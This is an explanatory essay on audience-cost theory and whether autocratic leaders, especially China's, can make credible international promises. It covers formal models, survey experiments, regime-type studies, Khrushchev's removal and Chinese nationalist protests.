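# Audience costs in autocracies and the credibility of China's international promises

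## What audience costs are and how they could make a promise believable

An audience cost is the extra domestic punishment a leader suffers for breaking a public commitment, compared with doing the same thing without having made one. Political scientists use the concept to explain how governments that distrust one another can still believe some of what they hear. Any government can easily announce that it will fight, pay or disarm. But if its leader would lose office or standing at home by going back on the announcement, other governments have a reason to take it seriously.

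Most research on audience costs concerns elected leaders. Scholars disagree about whether the reasoning extends to autocracies, where leaders don't face competitive elections. Some argue that senior members of a ruling party can punish a leader who breaks a commitment, some that a nationalist public can, and others that neither constrains an autocrat much. The answer affects how far foreign governments should trust China's international promises, including its pledges on artificial intelligence.

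### Tying hands and sinking costs

The reasoning goes back to the early Cold War, when the United States had to persuade allies and enemies that it would go to war over distant countries. As Reiter (2025) recounts in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, the economist Thomas Schelling used game theory to find an answer in the 1950s. A state can make a commitment more credible by making it impossible, or excessively costly, to break. Schelling called this tying hands.

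James Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, turned the domestic version of the idea into a formal model. Fearon treated an international crisis as a war of attrition, in which each side holds out in the hope that the other will give way. At every moment, each leader can attack, escalate or back down. A leader who backs down fails to carry out a public threat and is punished at home, more severely the longer the public confrontation has lasted. Leaders who don't intend to fight therefore have a reason to back down early, so staying in reveals something about a leader's willingness to fight. In the model, military strength and the stakes of the dispute, so far as both sides can observe them, have no direct effect on the outcome once the crisis has begun. The outcome depends on which leader would be punished more at home for backing down.

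*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) compared two ways leaders can make themselves believed, tying hands and sinking costs. A leader who ties hands creates a cost that they bear only if they later fail to follow through. A leader who sinks costs spends money at the outset, for example by mobilising troops, and cannot recover it whatever happens next. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either method, and they do better on average by tying hands, even though doing so carries a greater risk of war. Fearon acknowledged that real leaders sometimes do bluff, and *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (Slantchev, 2005) offered one reason. Mobilising an army costs money regardless of the outcome, but it also improves the chance of winning, so it both sinks costs and ties hands. When a model includes both effects, bluffing becomes possible.

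Researchers soon applied the distinction beyond crises. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, for instance, applied it to how international bodies influence their member states. The distinction matters a lot for promises in practice. Dismantling a weapons plant sinks a cost that outsiders can inspect, but merely declaring that the state will not build the weapon sinks none, so any credibility the declaration adds has to come from what would happen to the leader after a breach.

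### A difference between two punishments

A leader who promises not to build a weapon and then builds it may face anger from people who object to the weapon itself. They would have been just as angry had the leader never promised anything, and that part of their anger is not an audience cost. The audience cost is what remains after a subtraction:

audience cost = punishment for the act after a contrary commitment − punishment for the same act with no commitment

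In *The Foundations of Domestic Audience Costs*, Tomz (2009) measured an audience cost using a 2004 survey of a random sample of 1,127 American adults. All of them read about a country that invaded its neighbour and won. Half read that the US president had stayed out, and the other half read that the president had threatened to intervene and then had not done so. Among those who read about the empty threat, 49 per cent disapproved of the president's conduct, compared with 33 per cent of those whose president stayed out. The audience cost was the difference, 16 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 10 to 22.

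Some scholars had expected the difference to be zero, because citizens might accept bluffing as a sensible tactic or care only about how a crisis ends. Others had expected a small reward for leaders who at least tried before conceding.

Levy, McKoy and colleagues (2015), in *Backing Out or Backing In?*, point out that researchers generally treat the baseline "stay out" condition as a public statement by the leader that the country will keep out of the conflict. That statement is itself a commitment. A leader could also say nothing, and the public might react differently if that leader later used force. The natural way to measure the cost of breaking a promise not to fight is to compare a leader who breaks that promise with one who fights after saying nothing.

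### Threats and promises

Fearon's 1994 model and most of the work that followed concern threats. Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, defines an audience cost as the domestic penalty for "making foreign threats and then backing down". International commitments include more than threats, and leaders break them in different ways.

| Commitment | Example | How a leader breaks it |
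|---|---|---|
| Threat | "Withdraw, or we will attack" | By not attacking (backing down) |
| Promise to act | A pledge to defend an ally or cut emissions | By doing nothing, or too little |
| Promise of restraint | A pledge not to use force or not to build a weapon | By doing what the pledge ruled out (backing in) |

Promises of restraint often serve as assurances, which are attempts to persuade another state that one will not harm it or exploit its cooperation. Levy and colleagues call breaking such a promise "backing in" and give examples from American history. Abraham Lincoln declared in his first inaugural address in 1861 that there would be no invasion of the Southern states, but by the end of June he was authorising an attack on Confederate forces in Virginia. Woodrow Wilson campaigned on keeping the United States out of the First World War, then took the country into it in 1917. If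 citizens punish leaders because they dislike a gap between words and deeds, they should punish them for breaking a promise of restraint as well as for making an empty threat. Survey experiments have tested this prediction with mixed results.

The theory may not apply as well to promises as it does to threats. Many people dislike backing down because it makes their country look weak. Levy and colleagues report that most of the respondents who explained their disapproval in the original American experiment worried about the country's reputation for resolve, and only a minority mentioned honesty. A leader who promises not to use force and then uses it may look dishonest or incompetent but is unlikely to look irresolute, so the most common reason for punishing a leader may be absent.

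A broken promise of restraint can also be harder to detect than an abandoned threat, because a government can break the promise in secret, possibly for years, whereas everyone can see when a threatened attack doesn't come. In Fearon's model, the audience costs of backing down rise as two states confront each other in public. A promise of restraint usually involves no such confrontation. It has to hold for years, while the temptation to break it changes and the audience that heard it thinks about other things.

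### What a believable promise depends on

An audience cost makes a promise more believable only if the domestic audience would learn of a breach, disapprove of it and be able to punish the leader, and if foreign governments recognize this beforehand.

An audience can most easily learn of a breach where journalists can report it. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco (2018), in *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace*, estimate that a free press can strongly increase audience costs. A small audience of senior officials may not need newspapers, since they can often see what their government is doing. But if the government secretly breaks a promise of restraint, the officials best placed to know may be the ones who approved the breach.

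An audience will not always disapprove when a leader breaks a promise. It may think the promise was a mistake from the start, or that circumstances have changed enough to excuse dropping it. It may also want what breaking the promise would bring, such as a stronger army or a disputed island.

Punishment can mean lower popularity, resistance to the leader's other policies, removal from office or, at the extreme, imprisonment or death. Fearon included kings, rival ministers and politburos among the audiences that had mattered historically, so the audience need not be an electorate. Angry people impose no cost if they cannot act on their anger.

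Finally, foreigners respond to what they believe about the leader's position at home. A party committee might be ready to depose a leader over a broken promise, but this would not make the promise more believable if foreign governments could not tell. The prospect of punishment also affects a leader's decision only if the leader anticipates it. Tomz and three students looked for this kind of anticipation among British members of parliament in 2006. In their small sample, 59 per cent of the 27 members who considered a prime minister's empty threat expected most voters to disapprove, compared with only 15 per cent of the 20 who considered a prime minister who stayed out.

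A broken promise may also bring a reputation cost, which is the loss of trust among foreign governments and publics. Even a leader who is entirely secure at home can lose that trust, so evidence that foreigners remember broken promises is not evidence of an audience cost.

### A worked example

Suppose that breaking a promise would gain a leader 10, in whatever units the leader values, and that punishment would cost 40. The 40 covers only the extra punishment due to the promise. The breach comes to light with probability 0.5, and once it has, the audience punishes the leader with probability 0.4. The expected cost is

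0.5 × 0.4 × 40 = 8.

This is less than 10, so a leader who weighs only these quantities breaks the promise. Now let the probability of exposure rise to 0.7, perhaps because inspectors arrive or the press becomes freer. The expected cost becomes

0.7 × 0.4 × 40 = 11.2,

and the leader keeps the promise. The tipping point lies at an exposure probability of 0.625. Because the quantities multiply, strength in one place cannot make up for a complete absence in another. If nobody is able to punish the leader, certain exposure still gives an expected cost of zero.

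A foreign government deciding whether to rely on the promise does not know that the gain is 10. If it regards any gain between 0 and 20 as equally likely and knows the other figures, it should put the chance that the leader keeps the promise at 40 per cent when the expected cost is 8, and at 56 per cent when it is 11.2. The audience cost makes the promise more believable but still leaves a good deal of doubt.

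The foreign government may still misjudge the chance that the leader will be punished for breaking the promise. If it thinks the chance is 0.1 when it is really 0.4, it will calculate an expected cost of 2.8 instead of 11.2 and distrust a promise that the leader is going to keep.

### Why elections seemed to favour democracies

In Fearon's model, the side with the stronger domestic audience is always less likely to back down, and his example of such a side was a democracy. According to Tomz, the usual explanation is that an unhappy public can remove a leader much more easily through an election than through a coup. A plotter who moves against a dictator may lose everything if nobody else joins in, whereas a voter risks almost nothing. Democracies also tend to have opposition parties and newspapers that publicise a leader's reversals, and foreigners can look up the date of the next election.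 Fearon suggested that clearer signals might ease the security dilemma between democracies, in which each state's efforts to protect itself alarm the other.

Politicians themselves are less sure. Tomz asked the British parliamentarians which leader would be more likely to lose power after backing down in a military confrontation. Forty-six per cent chose the democrat, 32 per cent chose the dictator, and 22 per cent saw no difference. With so few respondents, the 14-point gap could easily be due to chance.

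Those who chose the dictator said that a sole ruler cannot share the blame, that such rulers depend on an image of strength, and that losing power often means death for an autocrat but retirement for a prime minister. In the worked example's terms, an autocrat may face a smaller chance of a much larger loss, and a 0.1 chance of losing 160 deters as much as a 0.4 chance of losing 40. However, the argument about an image of strength applies to failed threats, and it is hard to see how it would apply to a broken promise of restraint. Later statistical work, also on threats, has found that most types of autocracy face audience costs similar to those in democracies.

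### Why history hides the evidence

Schultz (2001), in *Looking for Audience Costs*, showed why it is unreliable to test for audience costs by collecting cases in which leaders broke public commitments and seeing what happened to them. Researchers can observe an audience cost only when a leader incurs one, and leaders who expect a heavy cost try to avoid it.

In the worked example, the leader facing an expected cost of 11.2 keeps the promise, so the record shows no breach or punishment. The leader facing an expected cost of 8 breaks it and escapes punishment four times out of five, because the chance of punishment is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. A historian who studied only the breaches would conclude that leaders are seldom punished, because the sample would leave out the leaders who kept their promises for fear of punishment. Schultz used a formal model and simulations to show that tests of this kind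 understate both the average size of audience costs and the gap between democracies and other regimes. This also makes the theory hard to refute, because a record without punishments is consistent with either strong audience costs or none.

Survey experiments avoid the problem by randomly assigning which respondents read about a broken commitment. The results seem to hold outside the United States. *The Generalizability of IR Experiments beyond the United States* reports broadly similar findings from repeating four well-known experiments, including one on audience costs, in Brazil, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, Nigeria and the United States. However, all seven countries are democracies, and disapproving of a leader in a questionnaire falls short of punishing them.

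Other researchers infer audience costs from leaders' behavior. They model a crisis and calculate what size of audience cost would best explain the observed pattern of disputes, including the costs that leaders avoided. *Detecting Audience Costs in International Disputes* uses such a model and reports audience costs under various kinds of regime, with larger ones for democratic leaders. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco estimated audience costs for 125 countries. They also found higher costs in democracies, but democracies with an international rival score on average about the same as autocracies whose laws provide for removing the leader, a group in which they include China. These estimates depend on the assumption that leaders behave as the model supposes, and they measure the costs of backing down in military disputes, not of breaking promises. A legal procedure for removing a leader also deters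 little unless somebody is in a position to use it.

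## The case that party elites can punish a leader

In a single-party regime, a party organisation controls access to office and influences policy, so the party's senior officials are best placed to remove a leader. They usually know what the leader promised and whether the leader kept those promises. Some political scientists think this makes such a leader's commitments about as believable as those of an elected one. But the best-known general theory of how leaders stay in office suggests that in many autocracies these officials will stay loyal whatever the leader does.

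### Why a small coalition tends to stay loyal

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three co-authors set out selectorate theory in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). In their theory, the selectorate is everyone who has a formal say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the part of it whose support the leader needs to stay in office. In a democracy, the selectorate is the electorate, and the winning coalition is roughly as many voters as it takes to win. In a one-party state that holds uncontested elections, the selectorate may include almost every adult, while the winning coalition is a small group of officials and military officers.

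Leaders keep their coalitions together with public goods, such as peace or good roads, which benefit everyone, and private goods, such as lucrative posts, which only coalition members receive. When the coalition is small, private goods are the cheaper way to keep its support.

A member who thinks of backing a challenger has to consider what happens afterwards. The challenger may promise rewards, but once in power can choose a new coalition and leave the member out. In the basic version of the model, everyone in the selectorate has the same chance of being included:

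chance of a place under the new leader = size of winning coalition ÷ size of selectorate

If each member of a coalition of 500 receives private goods worth 10 a year and the selectorate numbers 50,000, a member's chance of a place under the next leader is 0.01. A member who helps to bring the leader down can therefore expect only 0.1 a year afterwards. With a coalition of 25,000, the chance would be one half and the member could expect 5 a year. The theory's term for the resulting attachment to the incumbent is the loyalty norm. It depends on the ratio of the coalition to the selectorate, not on the coalition's size alone. Ten officers drawn from a selectorate of twenty also have an even chance of a place under the next leader, so they have less reason to be loyal than the members of the coalition of 500.

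This weakens the case that elites will enforce a leader's promises. Officials who stand to lose nearly everything under a successor will tolerate a broken promise. Much of the damage also falls on a public good, the country's ability to make agreements, while the officials depend on private goods that the leader can keep providing. The theory predicts the most loyalty where a tiny coalition is drawn from a mass selectorate, and many single-party regimes resemble this.

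The strength of the prediction depends on who belongs to the selectorate. In the Soviet Union after Stalin, the Central Committee, with a few hundred members, formally chose the Politburo. A member of a bare majority had about an even chance of a place in the next coalition if the selectorate was the Central Committee, but almost no chance if it was the whole party, with its millions of members. The assumption of equal chances is also doubtful in a party with a settled hierarchy, because a new leader who needs experienced regional secretaries will probably keep many of the old ones.

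### When foreigners blame the leader

Fiona McGillivray and Alastair Smith, also one of the selectorate theorists, suggested in 2000 why elites might want to punish a leader. They modelled two countries that repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or cheat. They assumed that a cheated country stops cooperating only with the leader who cheated, rather than with the whole country as in the usual version of such a model, and starts again as soon as somebody else takes over. People in the cheating country can then regain the benefits of cooperation by replacing their leader. If the leader is easy to replace, he or she expects to lose office for cheating and so keeps the agreement.

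Suppose cooperation is worth 3 a year to a senior official, and the leader would otherwise stay for ten more years. Removing the leader then gains the official 30, ignoring any discount for the future. The official benefits if the effort and danger of removal come to 20, but not if they come to 50. Gibler and Hutchison (2011), in *Territorial Issues, Audience Costs, and the Democratic Peace*, cite McGillivray and Smith for the view that autocratic leaders are harder to punish than elected ones. On that view, the mechanism favours democracies, but it would also work in any autocracy where officials could remove a leader fairly safely.

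The argument is about cooperation, so it applies directly to promises, including promises of restraint. It also connects two otherwise separate consequences of breaking a promise, damage to reputation abroad and punishment at home. If officials think a new leader would restore trust, the damage abroad gives them a reason to punish the current one.

That only works if foreigners blame the leader personally. If they believe the whole leadership chose to break the promise, they will distrust the successor too, and officials will gain little from replacing the leader. Collective leadership makes a leader easier to remove, but it also makes foreigners less likely to think that removing one person has changed anything.

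### Removing a leader as a stag hunt

In 2008 the political scientist Jessica Weeks argued that scholars had underestimated how vulnerable most autocrats are. Ordinary citizens can rarely remove an autocrat, but senior officials sometimes can if enough of them act together. Weeks therefore compared autocracies by how hard it is for officials to coordinate.

Weeks likened the situation of officials who want a new leader to a stag hunt, a standard problem in game theory. Two hunters can catch a stag only if both go after it, while either can catch a rabbit alone. Both would prefer the stag, but a hunter who goes after it alone catches nothing. Similarly, even if all the officials want a new leader, each may do nothing because they aren't sure the others will act.

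Suppose an official gains 10 if a joint move against the leader succeeds, 6 from lying low, and −30 from moving without enough support and going to prison. If *p* is the chance that enough others will join, moving is worthwhile when

10*p* − 30(1 − *p*) ≥ 6,

which requires *p* to be at least 0.9. If failure meant an outcome worth 0, such as a quiet retirement, a chance of 0.6 would be enough.

Officials could solve the problem by telling one another what they wanted, but a leader who controls the intelligence services can stop them, because anyone who speaks up may be talking to an informer. Officials then praise the leader in public whatever they think, so nobody can tell how many others are dissatisfied. Weeks gives Stalin, Saddam Hussein and Augusto Pinochet as examples of rulers who used intelligence services to find opponents within the elite. In other autocracies, those services answer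 to a collective body such as a politburo or junta.

A leader who controls appointments can also make lying low more attractive by handing out offices. If lying low were worth 8 instead of 6 in the example, the official would need a 0.95 chance that others would join. If it were worth more than 10, the official wouldn't act against the leader even if success were certain. Saddam Hussein and Kim Il Sung gave top posts to relatives and loyal associates, who could expect to fall with them. By contrast, members of the Argentine junta owed their positions to the military hierarchy, and they removed three leaders during the junta's rule from 1976 to 1983.

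Weeks offers two reasons why officials might want to punish a leader for backing down. An empty threat may weaken the country's position in later negotiations, so even officials who favoured backing down could gain from a new leader. It may also suggest that the leader is incompetent. Weeks sees no theoretical reason why party officials should care less about these things than voters do. This assumption is plausible, but no one has surveyed members of a politburo the way Tomz surveyed American adults.

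Foreigners can see that a leader is at risk if they know officials could act against the leader, even if they don't know what each official thinks. Before and after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, *The Times* of London reported that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was under pressure from rivals. Foreigners who followed North Korea had no such reason to think Kim Il Sung was vulnerable, since he had once purged seventeen of the twenty-six Politburo members.

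### Khrushchev's removal in 1964

Khrushchev's fall is Weeks's main example of officials solving their coordination problem. The plotters waited until they had the cooperation of the KGB, majorities in the Central Committee and the Presidium (as the Politburo was then called), and support from party officials across the country. Khrushchev had no police force of his own that might have warned him. Nearly all the top officials kept their posts afterwards, which would be unlikely if a new leader redistributed places by lottery.

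It is less clear that party elites removed Khrushchev for breaking a commitment. In a report prepared for the Central Committee's October meeting, the Presidium member Dmitry Polyansky (1964) wrote that the Cuban missile crisis had damaged the prestige of the country, the party and the armed forces, and complained that Khrushchev presented a defeat as a victory. But the crisis was already two years old and was one grievance among many. A 1964 newspaper report in Papers Past, New Zealand's digital newspaper archive, reported 29 allegations, including errors over Cuba, Suez and China as well as nepotism, a personality cult and undignified behaviour.

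In the Cuban affair, the Soviet government broke a promise of restraint as well as retreating in public. In September 1962 it had announced that it had no need to station missiles in Cuba, while it was secretly doing so. Polyansky complained that the crisis had hurt Soviet prestige and damaged relations with Fidel Castro's government. According to the newspaper, party agitators criticised Khrushchev for putting missiles in Cuba at all. Officials could have made all these complaints even if Moscow had never mentioned missiles in public. The charges give little sign that Khrushchev was punished more for breaking the promise.

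The historical record also makes removing a leader look much less dependable than a stag hunt with good communication would suggest. Torigian (2022), in *'You Don't Know Khrushchev Well'*, uses newly available archives to show that the plotters against Khrushchev thought their move was highly risky and that he could have taken countermeasures. He had survived a similar attempt in 1957, when most of the Presidium turned against him but the Central Committee took his side. Torigian concludes that failed policies do not inevitably lead to defeat in such regimes, because their elite politics is personal and ambiguous. CCP Watch's interview *Joseph Torigian on Elite Transitions in the USSR and the PRC* summarises his wider research on Soviet and Chinese power struggles, in which prestige, old grudges and the backing of the security services mattered more than policy debates.

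If Torigian is right, a leader can't easily judge how dangerous it would be to break a promise. That uncertainty might make a nervous leader cautious, but it might equally persuade a confident one that keeping rivals weak and the security services loyal matters far more than keeping promises to foreigners.

### How targets responded to threats

Weeks tested the argument on 1,582 militarised disputes between 1946 and 1999, in which one state threatened or used military force against another. Following Schultz's earlier work, Weeks looked at whether the target responded with military action of its own. A target should be more hesitant to do so if it believes the challenger will fight, so types of regime that can generate large audience costs should face military responses less often.

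Weeks sorted autocracies into types using a classification by the political scientist Barbara Geddes, who had asked yes-or-no questions about each regime. In a personalist regime, the leader personally controls the security services and appointments to high office. Weeks also counted regimes that combined these features with party or military rule as personalist. A party state like China would therefore move into the personalist group if its leader gained enough personal control, and scholars disagree about whether that has happened under Xi Jinping.

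When Weeks compared democracies with all autocracies together, she found, as earlier researchers had, that democracies met less resistance. The result changed when she separated the autocracies by type. The estimates below control for relative military power, alliances, distance and the issue in dispute.

| Regime making the challenge | Predicted chance that the target responds militarily |
|---|---|
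| Established democracy | about .27 |
| Single-party regime | about .27 |
| Military regime | about .37 |
| New democracy | .44 |
| Personalist regime | .48 |

Targets were about 1.8 times as likely to respond to a personalist regime as to a democracy or a single-party regime. The difference between democracies and military regimes could easily be due to chance. New democracies did badly even though they hold elections. Weeks attributes this to foreigners' doubts about whether their new rules will last.

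Weeks repeated the analysis without China, the Soviet Union and several other countries that are often in disputes, and the pattern remained. The result for single-party regimes therefore doesn't depend on China, but it is an average, and any one country may differ from it.

Weeks also compared the argument with selectorate theory. On its own, a larger winning coalition predicted fewer military responses. Once the analysis included regime types, coalition size was no longer statistically significant, while the differences between regime types remained. Who controls the police and appointments seems to matter more than how many supporters a leader needs. But the two are hard to separate, since a powerful leader can shrink the coalition by filling posts with loyalists.

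### Problems with the measure

Downes and Sechser (2012), in *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility*, object to the data behind this line of research. They found that the standard datasets contain few threats, and very few successful ones by democracies. A border skirmish or the seizure of a fishing boat can count as a militarised dispute even if nobody has demanded anything. They also argue that the usual outcome measures do not capture whether a threat worked. A target may move its troops and then give in, or make no military response and concede nothing.

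Downes and Sechser used a dataset containing only coercive demands backed by a threat of force, and found that threats by democracies succeeded no more often than threats by other states. This supports Weeks's claim that democracies have no general advantage, but undermines the measure Weeks used to show it. It doesn't show that party elites punish leaders, because threats from different regimes would succeed equally often whether voters and party elites both imposed audience costs or neither imposed costs large enough to matter.

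Gibler and Hutchison found further faults in the response measure. The data include clashes between two armies, which count as answered because both sides took part. Non-democracies appear as the initiator in 353 of 451 clashes. Targets also responded in 117 of 120 wars, as one would expect of countries under attack. Other targets didn't respond because they didn't know anything had happened. In 1854, for example, Venezuela occupied a Dutch island for months before the Netherlands noticed.

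They also argue that a government whose territory is at stake may have to respond even to a threat it fully believes, because its public would not forgive inaction. When they accounted for clashes, occupations and seizures, the apparent advantage of democracies was no longer significant. It was significant again in disputes that did not concern territory.

These criticisms may also affect the contrast between single-party and personalist regimes. If personalist rulers get into more border clashes, their targets will respond more often for reasons unrelated to credibility. Weeks controlled for the issue in dispute, which partly addresses the criticism about territory, but not for whether the dispute was a clash. Gibler and Hutchison compared democracies only with non-democracies as a group, so they did not test whether the gap between types of autocracy remains after their corrections.

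Weeks considered a rival explanation for the gap. Personalist rulers often weaken their own armies to prevent coups, so targets may resist these rulers because their armies are weak, not because their threats lack credibility. But among the other regimes, a challenger's share of military capabilities did not predict whether the target responded, which makes this explanation less likely.

### Estimates for individual countries

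Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco avoid the response measure by estimating each country's audience costs from its behavior throughout its disputes. For each month from 1993 to 2007, they recorded whether each country in 179 pairs acted peacefully, made a crisis-level move such as a threat, or attacked.

They checked the estimates against Weeks's categories and found that personalist leaders face lower audience costs than democratic ones. Weeks's later work uses the term "machine" for a civilian regime in which party elites constrain the leader. Machines had somewhat higher estimated costs than democracies, but the difference was not statistically significant. So a second method, which does not rely only on whether the target responded, produces similar estimates for party-led regimes and democracies. The two methods are not fully independent, because both use records of militarised disputes, which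 include many incidents in which nobody issued a clear threat.

The estimates have no natural unit, but they can be compared with one another. Autocracies whose laws provide for removing the leader, including China and Vietnam, average 12, while autocracies without such laws, including Saudi Arabia, average 8. Democracies with a directly elected leader and no international rival average 17. China falls near the middle of the 125 countries, close to Kenya, Australia and Germany. The estimates are only weakly related to the size of the winning coalition, with a rank correlation of 0.13 in the expected direction.

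China's position suggests that its leaders behaved in disputes as though backing down would be fairly damaging to them, but it doesn't show who would have punished them. Fear of party elders, the army or a nationalist public could explain this behavior, as could a leader's own dislike of losing face. The data also end in 2007, five years before Xi became party leader, and Weeks's data end in 1999.

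### From threats to promises

All of this statistical evidence comes from military disputes, but some of it should also apply to promises. Officials who can meet, count their supporters and remove a leader safely can do so over a broken treaty as well as an empty threat, but they can't do so over either if the leader controls the police and everyone's career. Weeks's contrast between single-party and personalist regimes therefore helps to judge whether anyone can enforce a promise.

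Party officials may not want to punish a leader for breaking a promise of restraint, since breaking one does not make the leader look irresolute. They might still object if they wanted further agreements and thought that foreigners would refuse to deal with that leader again. McGillivray and Smith's argument fits this case better than Weeks's does, but it applies only if foreigners learn of the breach and officials value the lost cooperation more than whatever the breach gained.

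The dispute data may contain indirect evidence about promises. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, point out that a coercive demand succeeds only if the target believes both that it will suffer if it refuses and that it will be left alone if it complies. A government that expects further demands has little reason to concede, even to a threat it believes. Personalist rulers may therefore meet more resistance partly because targets don't trust them to stop making demands. By the same reasoning, the low response rate for single-party regimes could mean that targets believe these regimes' assurances as well as their threats. The data can't separate the effect of assurances from that of threats, because they record only whether the target responded, not what it believed.

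Weeks's later book (2014) bears more directly on restraint. *Credible Autocracies* (Perry 2021) summarises it as finding that the most peaceful autocracies are those run by civilians under party constraint. One explanation is that party officials who can remove a leader discourage risky wars. If so, a leader may keep a promise not to attack because officials would oppose the attack even if no one had promised anything. That would give foreigners good reason to expect restraint, but it isn't an audience cost, and it doesn't protect them when officials favour what the leader promised not to do.

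A leader whom party elites would punish for backing down won't necessarily show restraint. In Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco's model, raising a country's audience costs made that country more likely to start disputes in 81 per cent of the cases they examined, because its leaders could expect opponents to give way. The overall effect was still more often peaceful, since opponents became less willing to start disputes.

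In Perry's account, the leader and senior officials of a party-led autocracy fear being removed by one another, so they build institutions that share power and information. Perry argues that these institutions also make policy slower to change, which allows another party-led regime to expect an agreement to outlast the leader who signed it. When both governments had strong parties, they were 44 per cent less likely to enter a militarised dispute than pairs with differing party strength. This figure measures disputes rather than compliance with agreements, for which there is separate cross-national evidence. Pairs of a democracy and a strong-party autocracy, however, were 61 per cent more likely to enter a dispute than pairs with differing party strength. Party institutions may therefore be much less reassuring to Washington or Tokyo than to other party-led governments.

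## The case that nationalist protest binds Chinese leaders

Weeks looked for audience costs among senior officials. The political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss argues that ordinary citizens can also punish a Chinese leader for giving way to foreigners, provided the leader has first allowed them to protest in the streets.

*Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China* (Weiss 2013) developed the argument from two crises between China and the United States. Weiss's book *Powerful Patriots* (2014) extended it to the period from 1978 to 2012. According to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2014), the book draws on more than 170 interviews and covers dozens of anti-foreign protests, including some that the authorities prevented. The prevented protests matter because half of the argument is about what foreigners learn when a protest doesn't happen.

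### How a protest could tie a leader's hands

The argument starts from the danger that an anti-foreign protest poses to the government that permits it. People who gather to denounce Japan may start asking why their own leaders have been so weak. On 4 May 1919, students in Beijing protested against the decision at Versailles to give Japan control of former German concessions in Shandong, and attacked Chinese officials they thought too friendly to Japan. The government dismissed three of those officials, and its delegates did not sign the treaty.

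A protest is also much easier to stop early than late. At first the police may only need to warn a few organisers. Once thousands of people are marching, the government may have to use force against people who say they are defending the country.

A leader who lets a protest grow takes a risk that foreigners can see. Weiss argues that this shows resolve in two ways. The threat of unrest shows how much the leader is willing to risk over the dispute, and the crowd makes it politically harder to concede. The foreign government then has a reason to give way before the situation gets out of control. Stopping a protest early signals willingness to compromise, because the government gives up some of its patriotic reputation to keep a deal possible.

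A leader who allows a protest risks unrest as soon as the crowd gathers, whatever happens in the negotiations, so that risk is a sunk cost. The protest ties the leader's hands only by adding to the punishment for conceding. Case studies of protest can't easily show how much of that punishment is an audience cost, because a crowd might be just as angry about a concession if the leader had never made a threat.

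Krosin and Shaver (2024), in *Media Freedom, Nationalist Protests, and Audience Costs*, built a formal model of the risk. In their model, a larger protest makes the foreign government more likely to back down, but each additional protester adds less than the one before. A larger protest is also more likely to turn against the regime, and that danger grows faster as the crowd does. A simplified version shows the trade-off. Let *z* be the share of citizens who protest, and suppose that the foreign government backs down with probability 2*z* − *z*² and that the protest turns on the regime with probability *z*². If success is worth 10 to the leader and an uprising costs 30, the leader's expected payoff is

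10(2*z* − *z*²) − 30*z*² = 20*z* − 40*z*².

In the model, the best protest size is a quarter of citizens, and the foreign government then backs down with a probability of about 0.44. If leaders would lose 90 in an uprising, the best size falls to a tenth of citizens and the chance of success to 0.19. The leaders with the most to fear from protest are therefore the least able to use it as a signal, even though their signal ought to be the most convincing.

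In this model, the danger of an uprising doesn't depend on whether the leader later concedes, so it represents the sunk cost rather than tied hands. Krosin and Shaver's historical examples are closer to punishment for conceding. They write that many Chinese people thought the government had responded weakly to the anti-Japanese protests of 1985, that protests against the government followed in 1986, and that party elites then removed the general secretary, Hu Yaobang. If that is right, protests can give officials an opportunity to act together that they otherwise lack. But Hu's opponents mainly accused him of tolerating calls for political liberalisation, and his friendliness towards Japan was a lesser charge. In Azerbaijan in 1992, crowds demanding a harder line against Armenia turned on President Ayaz Mutallibov when he seemed conciliatory, and he resigned within the week. Both leaders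 were accused of weakness rather than of breaking a commitment.

### Belgrade in 1999 and Hainan in 2001

In May 1999, during NATO's air war over Kosovo, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The US government said the bombing was a mistake, but few people in China believed it. In several cities, students marched on American diplomatic buildings and threw stones. The authorities allowed the marches and in some places provided buses. Hu Jintao, then vice-president, endorsed lawful protest on television while warning against excess. China also suspended military contacts and human-rights talks with the United States.

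In April 2001 an American EP-3 surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American plane made an emergency landing on the island, where the authorities held its crew of 24 for eleven days. This time the government kept students off the streets. The Diplomat's interview *Jessica Chen Weiss* quotes John Keefe, an assistant to the American ambassador, who recalled that the government had forbidden students to demonstrate and had repeatedly stressed that the collision should not become a major affair in US-China relations.

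Weiss concludes that China's handling of nationalist protests changed what American officials believed about its resolve. The 1999 demonstrations made a tough position more credible, while the absence of protests in 2001 reassured the Bush administration as the two sides negotiated a face-saving way to release the crew.

The comparison is suggestive, but the two crises differed in other ways. The United States had bombed an embassy in 1999, whereas in 2001 each side blamed the other for an accident and China was holding the crew. China was also close to joining the World Trade Organization in 2001 and was bidding for the 2008 Olympics. American officials could have inferred from any of these facts, or from what Chinese diplomats told them, that Beijing wanted a settlement. Keefe's recollection still shows that an American official noticed the ban on protests and remembered it as part of the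 message.

Anger over the embassy bombing did not bind China's leaders for long. By November 1999 they had reached an agreement with Washington on joining the World Trade Organization.

### The anti-Japanese protests of 2005 and 2012

In the spring of 2005, millions of Chinese people signed online petitions against Japan's bid for a permanent seat on the United Nations Security Council. In April, crowds in Beijing and Shanghai damaged Japanese diplomatic buildings while the police did little to stop them. Premier Wen Jiabao said the strong reaction in Asia should make Japan reflect on its past. The authorities ended the protests later that month.

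Japanese officials held the Chinese government responsible for the damage, and the foreign minister, Nobutaka Machimura, went to Beijing to demand an apology but did not get one. China kept opposing the Security Council seat and Japan never obtained it, though other governments opposed the plan too. Prime Minister Junichiro Koizumi publicly apologised for Japan's wartime conduct that April, but in October he again visited the Yasukuni shrine, which honours convicted war criminals among Japan's war dead. The protests gave China's opposition to the seat some popular backing, but it is hard to say that they changed any Japanese decision.

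One activist told Weiss that "the government uses us when it suits their purpose" and suppresses activists when it doesn't. The activist thought this let Beijing cite public feeling to Japan, which as a democracy respects public opinion. But if Japanese officials also believe that Beijing uses activists this way, they will treat a protest as a message from the Chinese government, not as a constraint on it.

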